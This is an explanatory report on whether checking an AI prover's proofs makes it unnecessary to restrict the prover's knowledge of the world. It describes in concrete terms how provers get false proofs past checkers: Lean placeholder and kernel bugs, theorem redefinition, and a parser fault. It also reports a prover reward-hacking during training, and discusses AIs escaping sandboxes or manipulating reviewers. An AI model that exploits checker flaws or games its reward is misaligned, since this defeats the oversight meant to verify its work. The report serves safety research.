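# Does formal verification make it unnecessary to restrict what an AI prover knows about the world?

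## Provers, proof checkers and provers trained without knowledge of the world

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, a chip or some other design meets a written requirement, with a computer checking every step of the proof. For decades people wrote most of these proofs themselves, which took so much work that the method was confined to small pieces of critical software. AI systems can now write many of the proofs, but nobody can fully understand how these systems work internally or vouch for their aims.

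There are two ways to make such a system safer. One is to check every proof it writes with a small program that people trust. The other is to train it only on mathematics, so that it has no knowledge of people, computers or the physical world to misuse. A system that knows less can also help with less, so it matters whether this restriction adds anything when every proof is already checked.

In this report, the prover is the untrusted AI that searches for proofs and sometimes writes the programs they are about. The checker is the small trusted program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. The specification is the formal statement that an output must provably satisfy.

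### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

A formal proof is a list of lines of symbols. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. In a proof that one plus one is two, S can stand for "the number after", so one is S0 and two is SS0. Two axioms define addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the first gives S0 + 0 = S0. Substituting S0 for S0 + 0 in the earlier line gives S0 + S0 = SS0, which completes the proof. A program can check each line by matching symbols, without any information about what numbers are, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why.

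Finding the lines of a proof is much harder than checking them. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes finding a proof as a search through all possible strings. The number of strings grows exponentially with the length allowed, whereas the time to check a given string grows only in proportion to its length. The paper's example is a checker for Metamath, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. It takes about 300 lines of Python and can verify any proof in ZFC, the set theory that mathematicians usually use as their foundation. Metamath's users run several checkers, written by different people in different languages, to lower the risk that a bug lets an invalid proof through. Levien wrote the original version of one of them, the Python checker *mmverify.py*.

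A good prover shortens the search by breaking a problem into parts. If a proof is 100 binary symbols long, a blind search has 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to try, about 10³⁰. If the prover can search for each half separately, the count falls to 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁵, but it first has to find where to split the proof. OpenAI, describing its work on formal mathematics, adds that the possible moves at each step are infinite, because a proof may need a mathematical object that isn't in the problem, such as the particular x that makes "there exists an x" true. This is why provers are large learned systems. Checkers can stay small, and the slides *Metamath and Metamath Zero* present the separation of the two jobs as one of Metamath's good ideas.

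The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean: the checker, the axioms, the definitions, the specification and the hardware. It does not include the prover. Acceptance by the checker does not always mean that a statement has been proved. Lean, a widely used proof language, has a placeholder called "sorry" that can stand in for a proof of any statement, so Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, counts a proof as valid only if it also passes an audit of the axioms it rests on.

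### Proof-carrying code, from specification to verdict

The idea of accepting untrusted work because it comes with a proof is older than modern AI. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to operating systems under the name proof-carrying code. The kernel, the core of the operating system, publishes a safety policy, and any program run inside it must come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the general method. An untrusted code producer supplies the program and the proof, and a code consumer validates the proof once and can then run the program any number of times. The consumer has to trust its own validation algorithm and the soundness of its policy, but does not have to know who the producer is. If someone tampers with the code or the proof before it arrives, validation will usually fail, and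 if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe.

In a small example from Necula, the consumer is the run-time system of a compiler for the programming language Standard ML. An outsider offers it a fast routine, written by hand in machine instructions, that adds up the numbers in a list. Each item in the list is either an integer or a pair of integers.

The specification first defines how such lists are stored in memory. An empty list is the value zero, and any other list is the address of a cell that holds the first item and the rest of the list. Rules follow from this definition, such as that a program may safely read memory at the address of a nonempty list. For this routine, the policy also specifies that a certain register (a storage slot in the processor) holds a list of the right kind on entry and an integer on exit.

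The program is a loop of a few instructions that goes through the list and keeps a running total. The producer writes an invariant at the head of the loop, a statement that has to hold on every pass. The invariant here is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer.

A mechanical procedure turns the program and the policy into a single logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. In this example, the formula has two parts. The first is that if the register holds a list on entry, then it still holds a list when the loop begins, and the running total, which starts at zero, is an integer. The second is that each pass through the loop reads only safe addresses and preserves the invariant, and that the total meets the exit condition when the list runs out. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof.

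The consumer computes the formula itself from the code it has received, rather than trusting the producer's, and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. If it does, the routine runs at full speed with no further checks.

The exit condition in this example requires only an integer, not the sum. A routine that ignored the list and always returned zero would also pass, and rightly, because the policy concerned the safe use of memory and the consumer got that. A stricter specification could require the sum. Some of this freedom, called slack, remains whenever more than one output satisfies the specification.

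Tegmark and Omohundro want to build AI safety on the same scheme. They divide the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and AI does most of the rest. It may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". By late 2025 this had become partly practical. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that when people supplied only the specification, AI systems produced code with a valid proof in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When people also supplied the code and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

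A host can specify completely what a program may do to its memory, but whether a robot will injure someone depends on facts about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three components for this wider problem. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including the uncertainty. The safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier, which covers both the prover and the proof checker, supplies a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. Ideally this is a proof, but it may be something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of failure. One of the paper's examples is translating programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain classes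 of security hole, and the world model only needs to contain the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach "agnostic" about how the AI at its core was created and how it is contained. If the verifier and the world model together establish safety, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. A designer who has the guarantee therefore seems not to need to care what the AI knows.

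### Ways of withholding world knowledge

Yet the same authors propose limiting what a prover learns. They describe an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem-proving program and may only add to a library of formal facts. Its training exposes it only to mathematics and computer science written in natural language, so it would have no significant knowledge of the world beyond those fields. They expect this to restrict its potential for power-seeking. They present this as a way to automate proof-writing "without raising significant safety concerns", which suggests that they see some danger in a prover even when its proofs will be checked.

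World knowledge here means information about people, institutions, computers and the physical world, as opposed to formal mathematics. A restricted prover is one that its makers deliberately train without this information. Dalrymple and colleagues' agent is only partly restricted, because the computer science literature is full of information about computers, including how their security fails. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about only one part of world knowledge, an AI's models of human values, thinking and behaviour.

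The strictest version of the restriction comes from a commenter on *Tools versus agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter imagined a "Math Oracle" that receives a set of axioms and a target statement and tries to output a proof or disproof as fast as possible. It also knows its own source code and a description of an idealised computing environment, but nothing about the real machine it runs on. Its operators reset it after each problem so that it cannot accumulate knowledge. The commenter argued that even an ideal reasoner could not work out from so little which world it was in, because a great many worlds could contain the same axioms and code. Another participant replied that such a system could discover only abstract mathematics, which "isn't going to change the world", and would become interesting only once somebody gave it some physics. The commenter thought abstract mathematics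 immensely useful by itself. How much a restricted prover can achieve is partly an empirical matter, but this exchange shows that the restriction needs a justification, because the people who impose it give up some of what the prover could do.

World knowledge can enter a prover by several routes, each of which needs its own measure. The largest is training data. A prover built on a language model can learn from textbooks, online forums and academic papers as well as from formal proofs, which *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) describes as part of the appeal of such models. Leaving out general internet text removes most of what the model would learn about people. Training only on formal mathematics also removes the textbooks and papers, but it leaves far fewer examples. Self-play, in which a system sets itself new problems and learns from solving them, can help with this shortage, but its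 use does not show that a prover is restricted. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) used a language model in two roles, proposing conjectures and proving them. The model may still retain whatever it learned from general text before self-play began.

The problem itself can also contain information about the world. A program submitted for verification may have comments in English or a variable called "patient_dose". The people who submit it can delete the comments and replace such names with arbitrary strings, since neither affects whether a proof is valid. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested how similar renaming affects AI models. Li took 68 Lean exercises that build up arithmetic from axioms much like the two above, replaced the names of definitions, axioms and theorems with increasingly random strings, and gave five models five attempts at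 each exercise at each level of randomness. All five became slower. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved significantly fewer problems, but GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did not.

So the better provers can do without meaningful names, at least in elementary arithmetic. Renaming does not make a prover ignorant, however. It leaves the logical structure intact, and Li grants that a model might recognise ordinary arithmetic underneath, though there was no mention of this in the output of any of the five. More importantly, renaming hides the subject of the present problem but removes nothing the model learned in training, such as GPT-5's knowledge of what a hospital is.

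Some problems cannot be posed to a prover without telling it something about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind applications such as household robots and medical diagnosis, for which the world model would describe homes or human physiology. A prover asked to show that a system is safe relative to such a model must be given at least part of the model. It is easier to restrict what a prover knows when it works on pure mathematics or self-contained programs, because the specification reveals little about the world.

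A prover can also learn about the world from the machine it runs on. Its operators can withhold any description of the processor, the operating system and the network, and can erase the prover's memory between problems, as the Math Oracle proposal requires. These measures are easy to implement, but they give little protection if the prover was trained on hardware manuals.

### When a safeguard is redundant

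A channel is any route by which a prover's choices can affect the world. For a safeguard A, let C(A) be the set of harmful channels that A closes. If the safeguards B₁, …, Bₖ are already in use, then A is redundant exactly when

C(A) ⊆ C(B₁) ∪ … ∪ C(Bₖ),

that is, when every harmful channel that A closes is one that some other safeguard in use has already closed.

On this definition, whether a safeguard is redundant depends on what else is in place. Two locks on the same door can each be redundant given the other, but that doesn't mean the owner can remove both. "Closed" is also meant strictly. If a checker has a fault that a clever prover could exploit, the channel of false proofs is still open, and a prover too ignorant to find the fault is safer than one that could find it.

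Under this definition, someone who thinks restriction is redundant must account for every harmful channel that the prover's ignorance closes. Someone who disagrees needs only one channel that ignorance closes and that neither proof checking nor a less demanding measure already in use would close. Finding a channel that checking leaves open is not enough, because ignorance may leave it open too.

The question is whether withholding world knowledge from a prover closes any harmful channel that stays open when a sound checker examines every finished proof and people take whatever simpler precautions are available. There are four possible channels. The prover may be free to choose among many valid outputs, put messages in the text of a proof, or influence what people decide to specify. Its search may also have effects on its machine, or beyond it, before there is a finished proof to check.

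How much of a prover's output a checker passes on depends partly on what people want from it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a checker that reports a single bit, proved or not proved, and discards the proof. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether a theorem holds, but someone who wants a program has to take the program itself, including whatever choices the prover made in writing it.

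None of this depends on whether the prover is aligned, meaning that its aims agree with those of its users. Checking and restriction are both precautions for when nobody knows whether it is. A proof's correctness doesn't show whether the prover is aligned, since an aligned prover can make a mistake, which the checker will reject, and a hostile one can write a correct proof. If people could establish that a prover was aligned, they would need either precaution much less.

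The checker establishes whether the proofs are correct, provided its trusted base is sound, so their correctness is not the question here. But it cannot establish whether the statement proved is the one somebody had in mind. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* singles this out as the one thing no proof assistant can guarantee. A correct proof can also come with a harmful effect that the specification does not cover.

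## The argument that a checked proof makes the prover's motives irrelevant

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can demand a safety proof even from an AI that nobody can interpret, and can validate it "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that wrote it, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. They do not discuss what such an AI should know about the world, but their argument can be extended to that question. If it doesn't matter whether the prover is hostile, it shouldn't matter how much a hostile prover knows, so restricting its knowledge gains nothing.

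Set out in full, this argument has four premises:

1. The checker accepts only real proofs of the stated theorem.
2. The theorem says what people need.
3. The prover affects the world only through outputs that the checker has accepted.
4. Any output that meets the specification is acceptable.

The conclusion is that the prover's motives make no difference to what happens to people, so restriction is redundant.

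Premise 1 on its own is enough for the claim about alignment status. Let A(S, o, p) mean that the checker accepts the text p as a proof that the output o meets the specification S. The premise is then that, for every S, o and p,

A(S, o, p) ⇒ o meets S.

The prover does not appear in this formula, so the formula holds for any prover's work, even if the prover is hostile or picks its symbols at random.

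A checked proof establishes what is true of the output, but the effects on people also depend on the other premises. The prover's only effects are those of accepted outputs (premise 3). Every accepted output meets the specification (premise 1), and whatever meets the specification does no harm (premises 2 and 4). If all four premises hold, the prover can do no harm, so restricting what it knows would not prevent any. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise.

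Premises 2 and 4 are easy to confuse. If people want the routine in Necula's example to return the sum, premise 2 fails when the specification requires only an integer and holds when it requires the sum. But many routines compute the same sum, and they differ in speed and in what they leave in memory. Under premise 4, it doesn't matter which of them the prover chooses.

Tegmark and Omohundro do try to make premise 3 true. They want chips that cannot run any program without a proof that it meets the chip's specification, and they want the same for drones and DNA synthesis machines. On such hardware, a hostile AI could do nothing without an accepted proof. Omohundro has since defended the basic pattern in forum replies. An AI that may be unsafe proposes actions, code or hardware designs with proofs attached, trusted systems check the proofs with little computation, and people can then use whatever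 passes. He thinks this could work even for a market of untrusted AIs. But he grants that an unaligned AI might hide and gather resources, and that the risk is highest in the period before all AIs run on proven infrastructure. In effect he grants that premise 3 is false for now, since an AI in hiding acts on the world without submitting anything to a checker.

### How false proofs get accepted

Premise 1 has failed repeatedly in practice, although it looks like the safest of the four. Most of the recorded failures concern Lean. A Lean proof starts as a file of commands. Many of these are tactics, small programs that work out steps of the proof automatically. Lean's front end runs the commands and assembles a complete proof, which the kernel then checks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that only the kernel provides mathematical certainty.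 If the software around the kernel reports success on something the kernel never approved, a theorem will appear verified to users even though nobody has proved it.

This happened with a tactic called "apply?". In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, it could leave a placeholder in a proof, like the "sorry" described earlier, while a mismatch elsewhere suppressed the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, to this bug. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the same prover on PutnamBench, a standard set of hard competition problems, and audited the axioms behind every proof that compiled. With a budget of 128 attempts per problem, they rejected 8 proofs, and 19 when a tree search directed the attempts. All of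 these had passed both the compiler and a text search for "sorry".

A prover can also cheat by changing what the theorem means, without tampering with the checker. For example, if it can redefine "prime" to include every number, it can prove statements that are false of actual primes. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, found this general kind of cheating while training a prover with 560 billion parameters. Their software checked that each proof compiled and that the target theorem kept its original wording, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem, including imports and helper definitions. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of proofs that passed jumped. The team then wrote a stricter test that parses each file and looks for known ways of cheating.

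They compared two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems. One had continued training with the flawed reward, and the other had resumed from step 80 with a repaired reward.

| | Flawed reward (step 100) | Repaired reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the stricter test | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

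With the flawed reward, more than 70% of the proofs that passed the original checks were fakes. The repaired reward nearly doubled the number of proofs that passed every check, but after 16 steps, 203 of the 702 apparent successes under it still failed the stricter test.

A prover can cheat more bluntly by declaring the theorem itself as an axiom, which makes the proof one line long. Lean also has a tactic, "native_decide", that runs a compiled program and takes the result as an axiom, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in this machinery have led to proofs of False, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, so a prover that can prove it can "prove" any program safe.

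Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a picture of Lean 4.33.1 displaying its blue check marks for an absurdly short proof of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove. The bug was outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts parts of text strings. The company's researchers found it while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to that point.

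In July 2026 Lean's developers had to repair the kernel twice within a week. The release notes of Lean (2026) credit the first discovery to Patrick Hulin, who had help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The second bug was worse, because a finished proof could exploit it even in a separate, isolated check. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that on 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no "sorry". Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

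Other proof checkers have had similar trouble, some of it with trivial causes. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found faults in three programs that check proofs of unsatisfiability, which show that no assignment of true and false to the variables meets a list of conditions. One of them, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8). Suppose the conditions are that variable 8 is true and variable 10 is false, and somebody writes 10 as "010". Octal 10 is 8, so drat-trim finds that variable 8 must be both true and false, and accepts a one-line proof that the conditions contradict each other.

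Philipp also found a solver, Sundance, that ignored some of the commands in its input, solved a different problem and attached a valid proof. A formally verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because it did refute the problem Sundance had solved. Philipp concludes that a checker must read the original problem independently and confirm that the proof applies to it.

### Defences against false proofs

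Most of these faults have simple remedies. Comparator, the tool the Lean community recommends for proofs from untrusted authors, combines several. People state the theorem in a challenge file and list the axioms they permit, as shown in the configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package registry. The prover puts its proof in a separate solution file. Comparator processes that file inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, then exports the proof and passes it to the kernel. If everything succeeds, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge file, so the prover can't pass by redefining "prime" in its solution. *SafeVerify*, another such tool on Reservoir, also guards against added axioms, altered definitions and buggy tactics.

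Reservoir lists the conditions for Comparator's guarantee. The sandbox must work, and the solution must not contain an exploit that escapes from it, because a Lean proof file can contain programs that run when Lean processes the file. The kernel must also be correct. If the user turns on a second kernel, nanoda, at least one of the two must be correct.

A second kernel is a good defence against accidents. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in 10,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only about one in 100 million. A second kernel is a weaker defence against an author who is looking for errors in both. Nanoda did not have the kernel bug that Kumar found. But, according to Lean, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated nanoda bug that its maintainers had only just fixed.

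Using several checkers makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, provided their authors don't repeat each other's mistakes. Lean's Kernel Arena runs more than a dozen checkers, including some written in Rust, Haskell and C#, on a shared set of tests. Another approach is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) introduced a complete checker for Lean written in Lean, so that people can state and prove theorems about it. The checker runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the proof of its correctness was still in progress.

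Philipp took the idea further by having AI agents write all the code and proofs. For most proof formats, the agents produced two checkers and proved them sound with different tools. Together, the checkers certified all 3,726 queries in a test set drawn from program verification. The checker also rejected all five false proofs that Philipp submitted as a test.

The ordinary software around the checkers did much worse. Philipp attacked it too and found six gaps. In one, a small change to the routine that prints the verdict made a checker print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had just rejected. Philipp closed the gaps but grants that the repairs stop only the attacks he had thought of. The design still depends on a proof assistant's kernel, several compilers, the programs that read the input and the human review of the specifications. Nearly all the agents ran on the same AI model, so their reviews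 of each other's work may miss the same errors.

Premise 1 was therefore false of much ordinary practice in 2025 and 2026. It is nearly true when the statement is fixed, the list of axioms is short, the check runs in isolation, and two or three independent kernels check the proof. Failures are also unusually easy to repair because proofs do not change, so when somebody finds a bug, people can fix the checker and recheck every stored proof. But they cannot undo what an unsafe program has done in the meantime.

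### Would an ignorant prover exploit a flawed checker?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If a flawed checker rewards "apply?" in certain places, a prover that happens to use it there will learn to do so more often. This trick requires only knowledge of Lean, which even a restricted prover needs to write Lean proofs. The prover can learn it without knowing what a checker is or that anyone is relying on the result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained with reinforcement learning to find any loophole that increases their reward.

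No experiment described above used a restricted prover, so this remains an inference. LongCat-Flash-Prover is a general language model and did almost as well on general reasoning tests as its predecessor, so its knowledge of software may have helped it cheat. But a prover does not need such knowledge to find loopholes by trial and error, so restricting what it knows about the world is a poor defence against them. Repairing the reward, as Wang and colleagues did, deals with the cause of the cheating.

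Other exploits are much harder to find by chance. A prover using Hulin's bug would have to write a program that interferes with the kernel from inside the same process. A prover escaping from a sandbox would have to know something about operating systems. Kumar's double exploit required a known fault in each of two checkers. Restricting what a prover knows would make it much less likely to manage any of these.

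The dangerous knowledge is only a small part of world knowledge, though. It is about computers, and mostly about the source code and bug reports of particular checkers. A prover could lack all of it and still know what a hospital is. Withholding it might be hard if the prover is trained on public code, since Lean's source is public, but this would be a much narrower restriction than removing everything except mathematics.

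A prover's knowledge also affects what it can do with a false proof. With a proof of False, it can get any program accepted. If it knows that the program will control an infusion pump, it can choose one that works in every routine test and fails on a particular date. If it doesn't know what the program is for, the result is more likely to be wrong in a crude way that ordinary testing would catch. Restriction therefore adds some protection while checkers have undiscovered faults. But it is a burdensome backup for the measures just described, and the case for it would be weak if premise 1 were the only one in doubt.

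### A guarantee that holds for any AI at all

The most explicit recent version of the argument is Moon and Varshney's *Containment Verification* (2026), subtitled "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment". Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof for each thing an AI produces, whereas Moon and Varshney want a single proof about the agentic framework, the ordinary software that carries out an AI's requests to read files or use tools. If this software provably never performs a forbidden action, people don't have to verify anything about the AI.

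Their proof represents the AI as a "havoc oracle", a procedure with no body that may return any value of a type called Action. The type lists every kind of request the framework understands. Anything a real AI does, however clever or hostile, becomes a sequence of these values, and the proof covers every such sequence.

The theorem relates two descriptions of the framework: a simple abstract model and a detailed model of how the software operates. In both, each step takes an action from the AI, produces an event, such as reading a file or refusing to, and moves to a new state. The theorem makes two assumptions:

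- In the abstract model, no sequence of actions ever leads to an event that the safety policy forbids.
- The detailed model refines the abstract one. The two start in matching states, every detailed step has a matching abstract step with the same action, and whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

The detailed model therefore obeys the policy whatever the AI does. For any run of the detailed model, we can build a matching abstract run one step at a time, using the same actions. Every step of the abstract run obeys the policy by the first assumption, so every step of the detailed run does too by the second.

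Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy lets the AI read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. The verification language Dafny checked the proofs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the program.

The AI, its training and its prompts are outside the trusted base. The base consists of the policy, the rules that match the two models, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that hands over the AI's actions when the program runs. Such verifiers usually rely on automated solvers like the ones in which Philipp found faults.

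The guarantee also assumes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the interface they modelled. Direct network access or an operating system bug would violate this assumption. The models also leave out hardware faults and timing. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox as well.

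So they have proved part of premise 3 and still assume the rest. Given effect exclusivity, the AI cannot get a forbidden action past the framework, which is a stronger guarantee than an ordinary sandbox provides. But effect exclusivity is itself a version of premise 3, applied to the underlying machine. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is running arbitrary commands, the proof rules out almost nothing.

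Premise 4 remains open too. Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness and non-manipulation, because these depend on what the AI's words mean. If the policy permits sending a message to a person, it permits a manipulative message. An AI that knows nothing about people would be worse at writing one, so restricting what the AI knows is still useful against manipulation, even given their result.

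They advise combining their method with methods that act on the AI itself, and do not claim that it makes other safeguards redundant. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how an AI should be contained, and do not argue that a proof would make containment pointless either.

### An oracle that outputs a single bit

The argument is most convincing when the prover's output is as small as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the set theory behind ZFC, is a thought experiment that ends in such a design. It is a dialogue in which Alice keeps proposing safer ways to use a powerful AI and Bob keeps pointing out risks she has missed.

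Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on her ability to make answering questions its only goal. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link. He points out that the currents in its circuits produce radio waves, which it might learn to control. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He says it can still manipulate the people who read its answers, so she decides not to tell it about people. He says it may be able to deduce a great deal from its own code.

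Alice then limits what the AI can send instead of what it knows. She cuts its answers to a few bits. Bob objects that it could still signal through the time it takes to reply, so she fixes the reply time. He asks what use a few bits could be, and she suggests asking which of two policies would be better for the world. But an AI with the wrong goals could use even that answer to steer the future towards another hostile AI. Alice then proposes that the AI write proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proofs go to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work.

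This last design leaves very little for premises 2 to 4 to cover. People choose the theorem, nobody reads the proof, and if the verifier is sound, a 1 can only mean that a proof exists. The AI might still withhold a proof it has found, or affect its surroundings while it searches. Apart from those two possibilities, knowledge of people would be of almost no use to it, so the ignorance that Alice insisted on earlier is nearly redundant.

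Bob objects that the oracle is now useless. Alice answers that it could settle whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable, and might advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob wants something that would protect the world from more dangerous AIs, and proving theorems faster doesn't do that. He says researchers at his own institute hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want proved, because most of the work is thinking it up. He estimates that they would be a week or a month ahead if they had owned such a box from the start.

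Most useful inventions would fail Bob's standard for usefulness. His objection also fits research mathematics better than software. An engineer who has written a program and a specification knows which theorem needs a proof, and she needs only one bit from the oracle to learn whether it has found one. But the oracle cannot write the program for her or locate the errors in a faulty one.

Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest theorems, perhaps along with the outline of a design for a new AI. This alarms Bob because the AI would again have a rich channel to the outside. He expects it to hide some fatal trick in the design and prove something true about the design.

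## What ignorance of the world prevents, and how ignorant a useful prover can be

Bob worries that a hostile AI would hide a fatal trick in a design that people then build. To do that, the AI would need some idea of what people will build, how they will test it and what would harm them. The case for restricting what a prover knows is that, whatever an AI wants, it can't carry out a plan that depends on facts it doesn't have, except by luck.

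The Math Oracle, the forum proposal described earlier, takes this idea furthest. Its goal could be as simple as maximising 1/T, where T is the number of computing steps it takes to reach a correct answer, and it might rewrite itself until it was far more intelligent than any person. The commenter who proposed it still thought it safe, because even AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a learner with unlimited computing power, could not identify our world from axioms and source code.

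Bayes' rule shows what this claim requires. For two possible worlds w₁ and w₂ and an input x,

P(w₁ | x) / P(w₂ | x) = [P(x | w₁) / P(x | w₂)] × [P(w₁) / P(w₂)].

The input leaves the odds unchanged only if both worlds were equally likely to produce it. The axioms of arithmetic nearly meet this condition, because almost any civilisation that counts might write them down. The oracle's source code does not meet it. Suppose the code handles numbers in blocks of 64 binary digits, and programmers are ten times as likely to write such code in a world with one kind of processor as in a world with another. A reasoner that began with even odds would give the first kind a probability of 10/11, about 91%. One such clue is far from identifying our world, but a long program contains many. The oracle would be safer if it couldn't read its own source code, and it doesn't need to read it to prove theorems.

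### Models of people

The most developed argument for withholding knowledge from an AI is about knowledge of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox on data about an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Whether this should reassure the developers, and how much, depends on what the AI knows. If it knows about transport but not about people, its designs probably look good because they are good. If it also has a model of the people who will judge the designs, it may have fitted them to those people's judgement, including their mistakes.

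If an AI knows its reviewers, their approval can become much weaker evidence that a design is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), about 90%. If knowing the reviewers lets the AI get 60% of its bad designs approved, even though the reviewers are just as careful, the probability falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), about 61%.

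Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits. They put it in terms of mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When an AI models people, its outputs have more mutual information with the human judgement that is supposed to test them. Similarly, an exam stops measuring knowledge of a subject when a student learns past papers instead of the subject.

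For a prover, this argument applies only to what people judge for themselves. A proof checker matches symbols, so knowing what impresses people won't help a prover get a false proof past it. That knowledge might help when a person reviews the prover's work afterwards, for example to judge whether a program is well designed.

Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument is that bugs may leave developers with a system slightly different from the one they designed, so systems close to the intended design should be safe too. A coding error that reverses a system's goal would make a puzzle solver avoid solving puzzles, but it would make a system with a goal about human preferences pursue what people most dislike. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, and also the sign of a term that kept the text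 natural. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. A reward based on whether a proof checker accepts a proof could not have taught the model what its raters disliked.

Bugs can also turn a model of people into a means of manipulating them. An AI that can predict which mistakes its operators will make can more easily hack a supposedly secure system, hide its activity from them and talk them into something. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. They also warn that an AI that accurately represents what people care about, and tries to protect it, gives outsiders something to threaten.

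Two further arguments assume that modelling people could produce something like a person. A detailed enough simulation might be able to suffer, and mistreating it would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". Modelling people could also create subsystems with goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think it raises this risk only slightly. A proof checker can't prevent mind crime, because the suffering would happen during the search and might leave no trace in the proof. But a prover working on algebra has little reason to simulate anybody, so these arguments add little to the case for restricting it.

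### What Kumar and Garrabrant concede

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard these arguments as decisive. They think it is unclear how to put an AI without human models to good use. Even if it were superb at proving theorems, someone would have to use that ability to improve the future. People also tend to leave things they care about out of explicit specifications, so many designers would rather have the AI infer what they want, which seems to require a model of them. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well at some tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to decide early, because they should either model people very well or not at all.

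A critic has argued that withholding human models limits how useful an AI can be. The argument is that each bit of information about what people want halves the set of possible AI behaviours, so picking out a really useful one takes many bits. An AI that has all those bits already understands people well, whether or not anyone set out to give it a human model.

The objection is much stronger against a general assistant than against a prover, because a specification can replace knowledge of the world in narrowing down which program to write. If the specification allows only one program in a million, the people who wrote it have supplied about 20 bits of information, and the prover doesn't need to know why they wanted that program. Someone still has to write the specification, which is much harder for a hospital than for a sorting routine.

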